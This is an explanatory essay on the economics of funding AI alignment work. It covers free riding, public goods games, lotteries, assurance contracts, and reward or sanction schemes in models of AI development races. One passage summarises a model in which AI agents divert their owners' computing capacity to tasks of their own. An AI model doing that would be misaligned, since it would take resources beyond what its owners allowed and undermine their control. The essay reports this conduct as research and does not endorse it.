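# Can Outside Rewards Reduce the Free-Rider Problem in AI Alignment?

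## Why alignment work suffers from free riding

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and keep pursuing them as the systems become more capable. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, testing, security and the rules for how companies build and release AI. Many researchers think a very capable system with the wrong goals could kill or disempower humanity. If they are right, work that reduces this risk protects nearly everyone alive, including people who have never heard of the work.

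Economists call a benefit a public good when nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment does not use it up. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, compares public goods with three other kinds. An oil reserve is a private good, because its owner can keep others out and each barrel can be burnt only once. A satellite network is a club good, because its operator can shut people out but one more user takes nothing from the rest. Fish in the ocean are a common good, because anyone can catch them and they can run out. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are public goods, and the report examines whether the safe development of advanced AI is one too.

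Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions that make the temptation strong. What each person receives depends mainly on what others contribute, each person loses more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one person's choice hardly alters anyone else's. People in this position can reason that they will benefit anyway if the others do the work, and that their own share will not make up the difference if the others don't. The group then has a collective action problem, because each person does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Cullity finds the problem implicit in what Thomas Hobbes wrote about the state, and explicit a century later in David Hume. Hume observed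 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the project ends if he drops out, but that a thousand neighbours cannot, because each "would lay the whole burden on others".

### Which safety work is a public good

People can contribute to a public good by giving something up, such as money or working time, or by holding back from something harmful, and alignment needs both kinds of contribution.

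Published research is the clearest example of a public good. Once a method for detecting deception in AI systems is published, every company can use it without leaving less for the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the cost of such research comes up front, while much of its value goes to others. Governments fund basic science for the same reason, and the paper predicts that exploratory safety research in particular will be undersupplied. The inputs to this research, such as computing power and specialised researchers, are private goods, so a lab that hires a safety researcher takes that person from someone else.

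Restraint by developers is a public good too. A lab that slows down lowers the risk for everybody but falls behind its competitors. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes robustness in the same terms, with benefits spread thinly over many people and the burden concentrated on whoever delays development, restricts how a product is used or keeps emergency capacity idle.

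Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of three competing labs to estimate the effect of restraint. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all three have at stake, yet each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. Under Gan's assumptions, the labs race through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule setting the pace that is best for all three jointly would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4%. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan takes the 75% from another group's scenario as an illustration, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

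Companies capture part of the benefit of other safety work, because it helps them sell products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, lists worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to adopting AI agents. A company that makes its agent harder to hijack can expect customers to pay for that.

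Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from their owners' work to tasks of their own. Diversion makes useful AI work scarcer, so firms hire fewer people, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. An agent that gives some weight to its owner's profit therefore has a reason to divert less. But diversion also raises the probability of a loss across the whole economy, and the market doesn't account for this added risk because each investor takes that probability as given. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly argues that companies have little reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, since nobody will hold them responsible.

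In practice, the two sorts of work overlap. Blomquist and colleagues note that better reliability also improves performance, and that tools for understanding a model's inner workings may help someone build a stronger one. A lab then has private reasons both to do the research and to keep it secret. Free riding should be worst where there is no product to sell, as with open research on systems that do not exist yet.

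### How contributions add up

Public goods also differ in how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually added the contributions together, but that in practice the supply may instead equal the largest single contribution or the smallest.

The economist Scott Barrett classifies problems by whose effort determines the outcome, and the research group AI Impacts (2016) applied his classification to advanced AI. In his examples, cutting carbon emissions depends on everyone's total effort, since a tonne saved counts the same whoever saves it. Defending against asteroids depends on the single best effort, because one successful deflection protects everyone and a second adds nothing. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest effort, because a virus that survives in one country can spread again to the rest.

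Hirshleifer showed that undersupply is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule, compared with simple addition. Under the weakest-link rule, if the lowest contributor does less, the supply falls for everyone, including them, so they can't rely on others' effort. Everyone except the best contributor can stop at no loss under the best-shot rule, because only the best effort counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the predicted pattern. The exception is a good so valuable to one party that it will supply the good alone. For example, a large country would probably deflect an asteroid for its own sake.

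Blomquist and colleagues apply each description to a different part of alignment: total effort to shared safety standards, the weakest link to basic monitoring wherever anyone develops AI, and the best shot to breakthroughs such as new methods of formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification). AI Impacts also classed the technical problem as single best effort. It placed avoiding a race under mutual restraint, another of Barrett's classes, alongside the non-use of nuclear weapons.

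A small contribution is worth most under total effort. If alignment were strictly a best-shot good, a modest researcher's work would be worth nothing. But the best-shot rule describes the outcome after the fact. Beforehand, nobody knows whose attempt will succeed, so each additional researcher raises the chance of success. Suppose each of 100 researchers has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a method that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^100, or 0.995%, almost exactly 100 times the chance of one researcher alone. The combined chance falls further below the sum of the individual chances when those chances are large or when everybody tries the same idea. For early-stage research, then, total effort with diminishing returns seems the best approximation. Adopting the resulting methods is closer to a weakest-link problem, since a sound method protects nobody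 from a lab that declines to use it, and any estimate of a researcher's contribution has to allow for that.

### What one microdoom is worth

The private incentive can be estimated roughly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the figure of about $10 million at which US agencies value an average American life when they weigh safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones's later book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps both figures.

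A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe that kills or disempowers humanity. In a hypothetical case, someone can avert one microdoom by giving up $100,000, perhaps in salary. This example assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone.

- Value to that person: 0.000001 × $10 million = $10.
- Value to 340 million Americans: $10 × 340 million = $3.4 billion.

Each dollar spent on alignment work is worth $34,000 to the public but only a hundredth of a cent to the person who spends it. On $100,000 of spending, the private return is $10, or $50 counting the benefit to a family of five. To break even on self-interest alone, the person would have to avert 10,000 microdooms, or one percentage point of risk, single-handed. Self-interest is therefore not enough to motivate the work, and an outside payer would have to supply roughly the remaining $99,990.

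Free riding is a problem whenever averting a microdoom costs one person more than $10 and less than $3.4 billion. In that range, Americans as a group should want the work done, but that person has no selfish reason to do it. Above $3.4 billion there is no free-rider problem, because the work costs more than it is worth to all Americans together, not counting the benefit to foreigners and future generations.

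That upper limit matters. In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk, half of which money could remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. This comes to 2,500 microdooms for about $29 trillion, or nearly $12 billion each, which is too expensive. Yet the March 2025 draft gives an optimum of 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade on the same assumptions. These results are hard to reconcile, and the draft's formula appears to compare ten years of risk reduction with one year of cost. Jones still holds that the right amount is far above present spending, and Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports his minimum as 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones's argument is firmer on the value of life than on how much risk a dollar removes, which nobody knows. An early dollar spent on a neglected research question may remove far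 more risk than Jones's average dollar.

People are not purely selfish, and in theory very little altruism would be enough to justify spending the $100,000. Someone would need to care about each other American only 1/34,000 as much as about themselves. But few people apply such a weight consistently, and those who did would find many other causes just as pressing. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a person choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. The client believes that relying on such systems gradually disempowers humanity, and cares about this, but still chooses the AI lawyer to save $9,900 because one case adds so little to the problem.

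Whether preventing an AI catastrophe is a collective action problem also depends on when the catastrophe would come. Cullity argues that climate change is not a collective action problem among people now living, because the older and richer ones will mostly be dead before the worst of the damage arrives, and restraint would not leave them better off. The same would hold for an AI catastrophe a century away. But if the risk falls within a decade or two, as Jones assumes, prevention would save most of the people who could pay for it.

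### Public concern and the number who help

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% hold that view. By comparison, very few people work on the problem. A common working figure in 2023 was about 350 worldwide, and even a tenfold rise since then would mean only one for every 100,000 Americans.

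The contrast is not enough to show free riding on a huge scale. Telling a pollster that one is concerned takes little effort, and "somewhat concerned" may describe someone who worries once a year. Many people will not know that anyone does alignment research for a living, or that it takes donations. Cullity distinguishes collective action problems, which come from conflicting interests, from coordination problems, where people who want the same thing lack the information to bring it about. Some of the 73% surely face a coordination problem.

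Others may doubt that the work helps. In about a third of Jones's 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Someone who believes that one of those cases is true is not free riding by staying out. Still others would help but lack the training or cannot find a job. A free rider in the strict sense knows of the work, thinks it worthwhile, and could contribute, but holds back because the benefit will come anyway or because their own part is too small to matter to them. Polls of general concern cannot measure how many people meet all these conditions.

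The leading AI companies fit the description better because they understand the risk, their executives discuss it publicly, and they have the means to act. In Gilson's article, Jones calls their position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab expects the race to continue whether or not it slows down. Even there, leaving safety work to others is only part of the motive. Gan distinguishes a lab's failure to account for the danger it imposes on its rivals from its desire to beat them to a commercial prize. In Gan's model, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule when the full-speed risk is 75%, and for 44% when that risk is 25%. These figures are averages over the two orders in which the forces can be removed from the model.

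## How a reward changes the decision to contribute

An outside payer, someone who rewards contributors but isn't one of the people deciding whether to contribute, could supply the $99,990 missing from the microdoom example. Economists use a small model called the public goods game to work out how large the reward must be and what happens when it is too small.

### The public goods game with a reward

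Four players each start with 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common account. Each token in the account pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who gave nothing. A contributed token therefore produces 1.6 tokens for the group, but the giver gets back only 0.4 and loses 0.6. Each player ends with 20 tokens if all four keep everything, and with 32 if all four give everything. A player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends with 44, and a player who gives everything while the other three give nothing ends with 8.

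The giver loses 0.6 per token whatever the others do, so a selfish player keeps everything. If an outside payer adds a guaranteed reward of r for each token given, the giver's net result is r − 0.6. Once r exceeds 0.6, giving is the best choice whatever the others do, and the free-rider problem is gone. The players don't need to agree or trust one another. The reward only has to cover the giver's loss, which is half of the 1.2 that the other three gain in total. For the microdoom, the giver's loss is $99,990 and the others' gain is about $3.4 billion.

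A reward of 0.3 halves the loss from giving a token, but a purely selfish player still keeps everything. The reward changes the choice only of people who care about others' gains, but not enough to give without it. Suppose a player cares about each other player's gains a fraction *a* as much as about their own. Giving a token is worth 0.4 + 1.2*a* to that player, who gives without a reward if *a* is at least 0.5. With a reward of 0.3, an *a* of 0.25 is enough. If people's values of *a* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share who give would rise from half to three quarters. The payer would also be rewarding the half who would have given anyway, so each additional token would cost 0.9. If most people's *a* is close to zero, the same reward has almost no effect.

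A contributor who doubts that the reward will arrive needs a larger one. If the chance of payment is only 10%, the reward must be ten times as large, which means more than 6 tokens for each token given, or about $1 million for the microdoom. This assumes a contributor who cares only about the average payoff, but most people dislike risk and would want more. The required reward depends on the contributor's own estimate of the chance, so someone who puts it at 1% needs 60 tokens for each token given, even if the payer fully intends to pay.

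### Selective incentives and subsidies

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson used the term "selective incentive" for a benefit or penalty that depends on whether a person contributed. He used the idea to explain why some large groups organise even though each member could free ride. The American Medical Association, for example, lobbied for all doctors, but only members received its journals and its help against malpractice suits.

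A penalty of more than 0.6 for each token kept has the same effect on a selfish player as a reward of more than 0.6 for each token given. But if everybody gives, the rewards cost whoever runs the scheme at least 48 tokens, while the penalty costs nothing because nobody incurs it. However, a penalty requires power over people who never agreed to take part. A charity or a grateful stranger has no such power and can only reward.

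The players could also finance the reward themselves. If each paid 12 tokens into a reward fund, each would then give all 20 tokens, collect 12 in rewards and end with 32, which is better than 20. Yet each would prefer that the other three paid for the fund, because rewarding contributors is itself a public good. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. Governments avoid it through compulsory taxes, and an outside payer avoids it only if they have their own reason to pay.

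Economists call a reward per unit a subsidy. The usual rule, from the economist Arthur Pigou, sets the subsidy equal to the benefit that everyone else receives, which here is 1.2 per token. That is twice what is needed in the game, where every token costs the same to give. In reality costs differ, and a reward of $99,990 per microdoom attracts only people who can avert one for $100,000 or less. Someone whose cost is $1 million stays out, although the work would be worth 3,400 times that much to Americans as a group. A payer who offers the bare minimum therefore misses many costlier contributions that are well worth having.

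### Forms of payment

Suppose a payer has 32 tokens to spend in a game with four selfish players. Putting them straight into the common account would add 32 tokens. Using them to pay the players 0.6 tokens (or slightly more) for each token they give would bring in about 53. But with a fixed rate, the payer can't control the total payment, which would reach 48 tokens if every player gave everything.

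A fixed pool limits the total spent on rewards. Suppose the players share the 32 tokens in proportion to what each has given. Giving another token raises a player's share but lowers the reward per token for everyone, including that player. If a player gives x and the others give Y in total, one more token adds 32Y/(x + Y)² to that player's reward. Players stop when this falls to 0.6, which happens when each has given 10. The pool therefore brings in 40 tokens at an average reward of 0.8 per token. Bringing in all 80 would take a pool of 64.

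Each player's share of the pool falls as more people join. With the same pool and eight players instead of four, the players contribute about 47 tokens in total, fewer than 6 each. The total would never exceed 53, however many people played. A fixed fund for alignment work would likewise support a limited amount of work, however many people were willing to do it, and people who expected many others to take part would have less reason to start.

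A lottery gives each contributor a chance of winning a prize instead of a share of it. Morgan (2000), in *Financing Public Goods by Means of Lotteries*, analysed a raffle in which ticket sales fund the prize and the rest of the money pays for the public good. Morgan proved that a raffle with a fixed prize always provides more of the good than plain donations do. Buyers ignore both the benefit that their tickets bring to others by funding the good and the harm they do by lowering others' chances of winning. The harm partly offsets the benefit, so people give closer to the right amount. As the prize grows, provision approaches the ideal level without reaching it, if the players are rich enough to keep buying.

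For players who care only about their average payoff, a raffle is equivalent to a pool of the same size shared in proportion to contributions. In the four-player game, a raffle with a prize of 32 tokens sells 40 tickets at one token each, which leaves 8 tokens for the common account. Each player ends with 21.2 tokens on average. With the largest prize the players can finance, 64 tokens, the average rises to 22.4. This is more than the 20 tokens each player keeps when nobody contributes, and it requires no outside payer, but it is well below the 32 each would get if everyone contributed everything.

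The result depends on the prize being fixed. If the organiser promises a percentage of sales, each ticket lowers everyone else's chance of winning but also enlarges the prize. These effects cancel, so in Morgan's model the raffle provides exactly as much as donations would. Morgan also showed that an outside donor raises more for the cause by enlarging the prize than by giving directly. In the 32-token raffle, giving 8 tokens directly raises the common account from 8 tokens to 16, while adding them to the prize raises it to 18. In *Funding Public Goods with Lotteries*, Morgan and Sefton (2000) found that lotteries provided more than voluntary contributions in the laboratory.

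A winner-takes-all prize takes the same logic further. Morgan considered pools in which each share depends on contributions raised to some power. A higher power favours the largest contributor and draws more effort for the same money. But with four equal players and a power above 4/3, players would put in more than they win on average, so at least one does better by dropping out. If only the winner is paid, a researcher who expects to come fifth has no reason to enter. A single large prize therefore suits a best-shot problem, in which one breakthrough serves everybody, better than work that needs many modest contributions.

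#### Paying people when a project fails

The economist Alexander Tabarrok designed a payment for people who pledge to contribute when too few others do. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) starts with a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A resident who helps gains 900 if the others help too, but would gain 950 by staying at home while they build. If the others don't help, a resident who does loses 100, because a low dike is useless. People may therefore stay at home because they hope to free ride or because they fear wasting their effort.

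An ordinary assurance contract addresses the fear that a contribution will be wasted. Pledges take effect only if enough people make them, as on many crowdfunding sites. If everyone in town must pledge, free riding is also impossible, because one refusal stops the project. Everyone pledging is then stable, but so is nobody pledging, because a person who expects the project to fail has no reason to walk to the town hall to pledge.

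Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a bonus, which the promoter pays to pledgers only if the project misses its target. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which a pledge costs $80 if the project succeeds and the good is worth $100 to each person. If everyone else pledges, one more pledge completes the project and gains the pledger $20. If the others don't, the pledger collects the bonus. Pledging is best in both cases, so the project succeeds and the promoter never pays the bonus. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that such bonuses have also worked in laboratory experiments.

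The argument is weaker when the promoter doesn't know how much each person values the good. Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $1, and only that person knows it. Tabarrok calculated that a profit-seeking promoter would then require pledges from about half the people, and that the project would succeed about half the time. The promoter profits only from the chance that exactly the required number of people pledge, because every pledge decides the outcome only in that case.

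Tabarrok's paper gives expected profit as proportional to the number of people, but its own formula implies that revenue grows only with the square root of that number. Before subtracting the cost of the project, the formula gives about $2 from 100 people who together value the good at about $50, and about $20 from 10,000 people who together value it at about $5,000. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these contracts cannot raise much money unless the promoter can find many people who value the good above some minimum.

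Tabarrok limits the method to all-or-nothing goods of a known size, such as a bridge or a dike. That rules out most alignment research, which has no obvious target. A pledge by the few leading AI companies to slow down if all of them do would fit better, because everyone knows who has to sign. The contract could get them to sign, but someone would still have to check that they kept the pledge.

### A reward that depends on survival

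Some rewards can arrive only if humanity survives. Future people cannot thank anyone if there are no future people, and a promise to pay after the arrival of advanced AI is worth nothing if the AI kills everyone. Let P be the probability of survival if a person does nothing, e the amount by which their contribution raises it, V the money value they place on surviving, c the cost of contributing and R the reward. Without contributing, the person expects PV. With a contribution, they expect (P + e)(V + R) − c. Contributing therefore pays when

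eV + (P + e)R ≥ c.

In the earlier microdoom example, V is $10 million, e is one in a million and c is $100,000. The first term is $10, so the reward has to make up nearly all of the $100,000.

| Probability of survival | Reward needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | $105,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 |
| 5% | $2 million |
| 1% | $10 million |

The incentive therefore weakens as the expected danger rises. A promise of $200,000 that is just enough to persuade someone who expects even odds of survival is worth only $10,000 to someone who expects a 5% chance. Delay also weakens the incentive. If the money would come in 20 years and the person discounts the future at 5% a year, the reward needed at even odds rises from $200,000 to about $530,000. A salary avoids both problems because the contributor receives it before the outcome is known.

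Almost none of the incentive comes from the contributor's own effect on survival. When R is $200,000, the extra chance of collecting it, eR, is worth 20 cents. The other $100,000 or so is PR, the reward the contributor can expect for having helped even if humanity would have survived anyway. If the payer rewarded only a person whose own work had made the difference between extinction and survival, the reward would have to be about $100 billion to give the same incentive.

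#### Two stable outcomes

So far P has been fixed, but it should rise as more people help. Suppose 500,000 people could each avert one microdoom at a cost of $100,000, and the chance of survival is 10% if nobody contributes and 60% if everyone does. A payer promises each contributor $500,000 if humanity survives. The expected reward covers the $100,000 cost once the chance of survival reaches 20%, which takes about 100,000 contributors.

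Each person does better to stay out below that number and to join above it. If everyone joins, the expected reward is $300,000, three times the cost. Nobody contributing and everybody contributing are both stable outcomes, because no one gains by being the only person to switch. The free-rider problem has become partly a coordination problem, like the one in Tabarrok's town. Evidence that many people are already contributing would then give others a reason to join, and so would a bonus for early contributors.

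This assumes that the payer can afford $250 billion if everyone joins. The payer could instead divide a fixed pool of $50 billion equally among the contributors if humanity survives. The first few would expect billions each, so at least some people would contribute. But as more people join, each share shrinks faster than the chance of survival grows. Contributions stop at about 100,000 people, when each contributor has a 20% chance of receiving $500,000. The promise of a fixed payment per person would only begin to work at that number.

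A large AI company faces a different calculation because it can noticeably change the odds by itself. If a company has $500 billion at stake and slowing down would raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points, slowing down is worth $50 billion to it even without a reward. For such a company, greater danger can strengthen the incentive to slow down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms. Each chooses its speed at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but pacing is. Under pacing, firms that are level advance no faster than safety does, and a firm in front waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. At intermediate risk both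 patterns are stable, so the same two firms could end up in either.

Faster progress in safety widens the range in which pacing is stable. But even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms could, racing is also stable at some levels of risk. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress for a while, since a firm that cheats can then build a lead before the other responds. The firms in this model care only about profit, so the pacing it predicts requires no outside reward or concern for anyone else.

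### Rewards and sanctions in models of AI races

Between those extremes, companies may race even though all would be better off if none did, and an outside party might pay careful companies or punish careless ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches in a model of a race to dominate some field through AI. Developers meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. In each round, taking safety precautions lowers a developer's payoff and slows its progress. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

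If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the model has three zones.

- When the probability of disaster is below 33%, the developers as a group do better with unsafe development, and it spreads.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if all were safe, but unsafe development still spreads, because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize.
- Above 78%, unsafe development is so risky that safety spreads without help.

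Only the middle zone needs an incentive. In this model, it comes from other developers, not a government or funder. A safe developer can give up some of its own speed to slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting misconduct, or to speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishment generally works at least as well as reward in the middle zone, and it can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. A reward works only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. For example, if giving up 1.5 units of speed adds 3 to a safe partner, the risk at which rewarders gain an advantage over unsafe developers falls from 78% to 44%. Rewards beat punishments mainly in cases like this, where the giver loses a lot of speed but the recipient gains much more.

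Strong sanctions can also do harm in the model. When the risk is low, they suppress fast development that would have benefited the group, a problem Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards don't have this effect, so Han and colleagues favour them while a technology's risk is unknown, and favour sanctions once the risk is clearly high.

That advice relies on a model in which a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. If the disaster could kill everyone, a 30% chance of it would hardly be a reason to move faster, and most of the worry about over-regulation would disappear. The advice therefore applies better to products that might fail and ruin their maker than to the catastrophes that alignment researchers fear.

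The model also has a second-order free-rider problem. Developers who reward others always do worse than safe developers who accept rewards but give none, so rewarders stay rare. The few that exist still help safe conduct spread. An outside payer who didn't compete in the race would not have this disadvantage.

#### Later models

Later work by Han and others included sanctions imposed by institutions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to pledge safe conduct, and punishing only those who break a pledge. In a short race, this led to good outcomes at every level of risk, whether other developers or an institution imposed the sanctions.

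*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models two firms that do best by adopting different technologies. They can sign an agreement to do so, in which the firm with the more profitable technology compensates the other. An institution with a limited budget can reward firms that keep the agreement or punish those that break it. Although a unit of money changes a firm's payoff by the same amount either way, rewards produced more coordination at every budget, with an especially clear advantage when the budget was small. Rewards make signing more attractive, while the threat of punishment can keep firms from signing. However, the model contains no race and no disaster, so it is stronger evidence for rewarding firms that join an agreement than for rewarding firms that develop AI safely.

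*Trust or Check?* (2026) returns to sanctions, modelling developers and the users who decide whether to rely on their systems. In the model, strong punishment makes safe development the better long-run choice, while weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist or even take over. People may respond less to such risks than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found no significant difference in unsafe play between maximum private risks of 60% and 90%. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, still lists the choice of institution as a question for future research.

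Sanctions need no outside money, but they have drawbacks. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI system to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because its customers capture part of the benefit. A legal minimum raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophes.

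#### When rewards backfire

A reward can make AI less safe if it goes to the wrong company. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who divide their resources between performance and safety. In this model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely. Subsidizing a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps too, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more concerned often makes everyone less safe.

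A reward can also depend on the conduct it is meant to eliminate. *Both eyes open* (2023) considers governments that pay private regulators to supervise AI companies. A bounty for each unsafe company caught gives regulators a reason to build good detection tools, but they earn nothing once the companies operate safely. The alternative is to pay every regulator in advance and take the money back if the government later finds wrongdoing that the regulator missed.

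Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, works out how a reward for useful safety work can become too large. A lab discovers that its AI has a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning lets others prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the lab is ahead, and the rival may speed up in response. Without an outside reward, a lab that cares about the accident publishes only if the protection outweighs the added danger, so voluntary warnings lower the risk. An outside reward removes this safeguard, because the lab may now publish for the money. In Ding's numerical example, with the reward in arbitrary units:

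| Reward for a public warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 (the best level) | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

Ding chose the numbers as an illustration, but the pattern is more general. If the lab itself would lose enough in an accident, the best reward is zero. Another remedy is to offer the same reward for a confidential report to those who can protect against the danger. With a reward of 3.25, adding this option cuts the chance that a rival responds to a public warning from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

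*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes funding the reward with fees on the competing labs. An intermediary would match labs that could gain by sharing data or computing power, charge them a fee set to match the extra danger from speeding them up, and spend the money on alignment research. Labs would take part as long as the fee was lower than the cost of arranging the deals themselves. The scheme fails if too much of the research also makes AI more capable, since each deal then adds more danger than it removes.

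Even research with no such side effect may be a poor substitute for restraint. In Gan's racing model, forcing every lab to raise the share of computing power it puts into safety from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the probability is 4%. If these proportions are even roughly right, rewarding labs only for doing more safety research leaves most of the danger in place, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

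## Who pays for alignment work today

If the 340 million Americans who benefit in the microdoom example split the $99,990 reward equally, each would pay only 0.03 cents. But a giver gains no more from a dollar put into the reward fund than from a dollar spent directly on the research. This creates a second-order free-rider problem, because each beneficiary has the same reason to let others fund the reward as to let others fund the research.

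A government can escape the free-rider problem by taxing, and a rich donor can escape it by paying alone, but the donor also has to care about other people. Even someone who valued their own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the usual figure, would gain only $1,000 from averting a microdoom (a one-in-a-million chance of doom). A billionaire needn't care much about others to pay, because giving up $100,000 would hardly change their life. A company may pay because it gains something its rivals don't share, such as a more reliable product, a better reputation or first pick of new researchers.

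### Rewarding people who reward others

Another proposal is for people to reward both altruists and anyone who rewards an altruist. Even a selfish person would then have a reason to reward altruists, so the proposal would not need a dedicated funder.

Suppose a researcher gives up $100 and a neighbour pays her $110. The neighbour needs more than $110 from a third person, who needs still more from a fourth. The last person would lose money by paying, so they have no reason to pay. The person before them then has no reason to pay either, and so on back to the researcher, who has no reason to give up the $100.

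The chain could instead run in a circle, with everyone both paying and receiving. But in a closed group, the rewards members receive add up to exactly what they pay, so the average member gains nothing from the payments and still bears the cost of contributing. Someone who left would save that cost, and the others' work would still protect them. The scheme therefore lasts only if members also deny quitters something else they want, such as jobs, trade or friendship.

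Supporters suggest always being about 1% more generous than average and waiting for others to catch up. This limits how much the first people lose, but it gives selfish onlookers almost no reason to follow.

### Taxes and voluntary contracts

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) compares social norms, voluntary contracts and taxes as ways to pay for moral public goods, which are things many people want to exist for moral reasons. Its examples include reducing existential risk, which people may want for their own sake and that of future generations.

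Forethought, a research organisation, imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with something only they want, or with something everyone wants, but only a thousandth as much. Acting alone, they all choose the private good. If they all switched, each would get a million galaxies' worth of the shared good and be a thousand times better off by their own standards. But each would do best if everyone else switched and they didn't.

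Forethought doubts that social norms could solve the free-rider problem, because social pressure probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands. The alignment field is not much larger than that, so esteem may well keep its members working, but it can't get 340 million beneficiaries to pay for the work.

Voluntary contracts have a different problem. One stubborn or confused person can block a contract that requires everybody's signature, but if it requires only 90%, each person can hope that enough others will sign. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 90% chance of signing, and everyone who signs must pay if at least 900 do. One person's signature has about a 4% chance of bringing the contract into force, and nearly a 50% chance of making them pay when it would have taken effect anyway. Signing is worthwhile only if the public good is worth at least about 13 times the payment to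 each signer. With a million people, it has to be worth about 380 times the payment. In Forethought's own model, such contracts also usually fail among thousands to tens of millions of people, unless the gains are extremely large.

Alignment looks like an exception if people know that the signing rate will be almost exactly 90%. At $100,000 per microdoom, a dollar from every American would be worth about $34,000 to each of them, and in a group that size the good has to be worth only about 7,000 times the payment for the contract to work. But if the rate could be anywhere between 80% and 100%, one signature has about a one-in-68-million chance of changing the outcome, and the good would have to be worth 34 million times the payment.

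Forethought argues that Tabarrok's bonus for people who pledge does little to reduce free riding, because people free ride in the hope that the project will succeed without them, and the promoter pays the bonus only if it fails. Quadratic funding, which tops up donations from a matching fund, needs someone to supply the matching money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that, within some classes of one-off schemes, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good that nobody can be kept from enjoying.

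Forethought therefore favours taxes, although they force people to pay for things they don't value and may leave a minority's causes without money. Taxes have another advantage over contracts. People seldom spend less on themselves to give more when they learn that one charity does far more good per dollar than another. If they give a fixed share of their income whatever it achieves, a contract that makes each dollar go further won't increase their giving, but a tax will still collect the money.

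### Pay at AI companies

AI companies employ alignment researchers partly because the results make their products more useful. These companies reward full-time work on problems they have chosen, so an outsider who contributes a good idea usually gets nothing.

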